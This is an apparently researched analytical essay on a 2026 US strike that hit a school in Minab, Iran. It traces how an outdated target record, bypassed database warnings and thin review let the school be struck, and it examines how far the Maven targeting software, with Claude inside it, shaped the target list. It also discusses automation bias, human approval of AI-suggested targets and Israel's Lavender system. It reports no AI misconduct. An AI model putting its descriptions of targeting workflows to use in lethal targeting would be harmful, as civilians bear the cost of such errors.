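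Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 26 staff and five parents. Iranian officials and state media have given various totals, including about 150 the day after the strike, 168 soon afterwards and at least 175 by 11 March. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found that an American air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles.

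The public evidence of American responsibility is strong. Video that The New York Times (2026) verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel has denied any role. Officials told the newspaper in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

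Much less is public about how the school became a target. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials describing an unreleased Pentagon review. The main news investigations agree that an outdated record was at fault, but some of them may have relied on the same sources.

### A record nobody corrected

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building inside the naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the compound and the school had its own entrances, and by 2017 a play area was visible on Google Earth, but the American record did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database that assigns each site a number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that responsibility for this site probably fell to either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. An expiry date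 on the record would have shown the responsible office that a check was overdue.

One analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a similar account from Bloomberg's September investigation.

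Under a near-miss system, the analyst's note would have counted as a report of an error in the target list, and someone would have been assigned to correct it. Instead, the correction stayed for seven years where the people choosing targets did not look.

The Decoder also reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age does not explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the playground. To notice the mistake, someone would have had to check the image for signs of civilian use or compare it with an older one.

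The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A separate list can catch an error in the target database if it is not just copied from that database. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre's staff, which stopped its work on updating the list.

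### Warnings before the war

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the MIDB and MARS databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date and that staff had to update it before using it. 袁 (2026) summarised the report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. When the war started, many lower-priority sites still had old records, some of them ten years old.

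Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). No commander has publicly given a different account of that decision.

It made sense to update the information on launchers first, since they move. But updating the other sites later was a reason to attack them later too. Commanders attacked this one within hours of the war's start, even though a fixed building would still have been there the following week.

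Checking the fixed sites looks feasible, too. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a site's record with a recent picture, 1,000 sites take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The Israeli military says that it and the Americans spent "thousands of hours" on their target lists, and the New York Times reports that the two main American intelligence agencies for this work have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. Those analysts had other work, and some sites need far more than 20 minutes. Even if a full check would have taken too long, a quick audit was possible. If a tenth of the old records were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one bad record.

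A warning is easy to bypass if nobody has to respond to it. The database could instead have blocked the release of an expired record for targeting until a named officer entered a reason for using it. A hurried commander might still have overridden the block, but the investigators would have known who did so and why.

### Maven's part

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, had a large role in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them and helped evaluate strikes afterwards. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets.

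Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day because military records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that some staff had also expected Maven to flag out-of-date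 intelligence. The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings, which also describe several human failures.

Other officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

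The wrong label was older than Maven's recommendation, and armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency. American aircraft bombed the embassy, killing three people. The planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site.

But Maven could have made the strike more likely. A team that needs hours to prepare a list has more chances to notice a playground, and can put fewer doubtful sites on the first morning's list. A site may also seem more thoroughly checked once software has ranked it, which would be a form of automation bias. However, Bloomberg's sources describe a general attitude among staff, and nobody has reported what the person reviewing this site thought.

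Maven's logs could settle much of the argument. If Maven showed staff the age of the record and they ignored it, the main failure was theirs. If the warnings in MIDB and MARS never reached the screen, whoever connected the systems shares the blame. Testers could have found the second fault before the war by entering a few records known to be outdated and checking what Maven displayed.

### Who approved the strike

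No published account says that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In October the retired general David Petraeus said that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision in Minab.

Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the target, though CNN's sources attribute the approval to senior commanders. A three-star officer usually approves targets after legal advisers have reviewed them, and sensitive targets can need approval at a higher level. The known dispute is therefore mostly about what the approving officer knew, and whether that officer had any real chance of discovering the mistake.

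American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Minab strike. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

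Semafor reports that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A current photograph would therefore have been a much more useful check than a signature from another officer with the same file. Xinhua's summary of CNN's report describes a picture from December 2025, two months before the strike, that apparently showed many people playing in the school yard. The approval form could have required a picture less than three months old and the name of the analyst who had compared it with the record.

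### After the strike

American forces assess the damage from a strike in up to three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. Leaders had not ordered this stage by early July, according to CNN's sources, who called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes.

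A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the case needed an independent investigation by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that this investigation replaced the third stage. The need for independence is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own work, but it does not explain why other commanders could not be told that old records had contributed to the deaths. Officials could have issued a notice to recheck every fixed site with an old record without blaming anyone.

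None of these accounts describes a pause in attacks on such sites, though Central Command may have ordered one privately. An officer with the power to suspend a category of targets would have had to decide in the first week whether to pause these attacks.

### Responsibility

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Donald Trump blamed Iran in March and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

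The investigating officer reportedly submitted an initial report to Central Command in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded its release by mid-July. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on 3 November, but the report does not appear to have come out by early December. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

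According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, specifically an attack directed at a civilian object. A criminal court would require stronger proof and would also have to consider what particular people knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That charge is easier to support, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a state can breach this duty without intending to hit a school. If CNN's account of the bypassed warnings is right, it is strong evidence against the United States on this charge.

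### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a civilian use. The command has added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

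A second check can remove many errors, but only if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed sites have become civilian, and the staff's review catches 30 of them. An independent second check that catches 60% of errors would find 12 of the remaining 20. But if the staff missed those 20 because their records contained no sign of the change, a program that reads the same records will probably miss all 20.

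| Second check | What it uses | Wrong sites left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| Software rereading the same records | The data the staff used | Up to 20 |
| Software comparing each site with new, separate evidence | Recent pictures, public maps | 8, if its errors are independent |

By this standard, the value of Central Command's changes depends on what each one adds. Rereading the old record would have helped in Minab only if the software had flagged the record's age or gained access to the 2019 note. Using open-source information is more promising, because Semafor found a fair amount of public information showing a school at the site. Checking an online map might have been enough.

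Public information can also be wrong. Errors can spread from one online map to another, and an enemy could add a false clinic to protect a depot. If the same model interprets both the satellite picture and the map, it may make the same mistake twice. A person who hasn't seen Maven's recommendation should examine a sample of the sites that the software clears, since nobody would otherwise look at those sites again.

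Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and staff remove that target from the list, the old label can return in a later plan unless someone corrects the record. The new feature could also make staff less careful, because those who already expected Maven to catch old intelligence now have a better reason to. Central Command could test for this by adding known outdated records to training lists each month and counting how many the software and the staff each catch. No results from such a test appear to be public.

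### The September hearing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio reported their concern that the software has a growing role in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Critics applied this concern to both decision aids and weapons that select their own targets.

In Bloomberg's report later that month, Pentagon officials instead stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Their account and the witnesses' concern can both be true. In the Minab strike, by the officials' own accounts, people kept the authority to decide but approved a false description of the building. The witnesses' concern supports giving reviewers time and fresh evidence more strongly than it counts against decision aids,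 since a slower review of the same old file could have ended the same way.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A rule that a human must approve every target is less useful if few people have the skill to question a target.

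### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system raises a similar problem with people instead of buildings. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that a manual check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

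The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

The error in Minab should have been easier to catch than a wrong name from Lavender, because a playground is visible in satellite images. Analysts often cannot see whether someone belongs to an armed group and may have to infer it from phone records and personal contacts. If Lavender drew on the same records, an analyst who looked them up again would be repeating its check. To judge the Israeli military's claim of independent verification, outsiders would need to know what other evidence its analysts consulted and how often they rejected a name.
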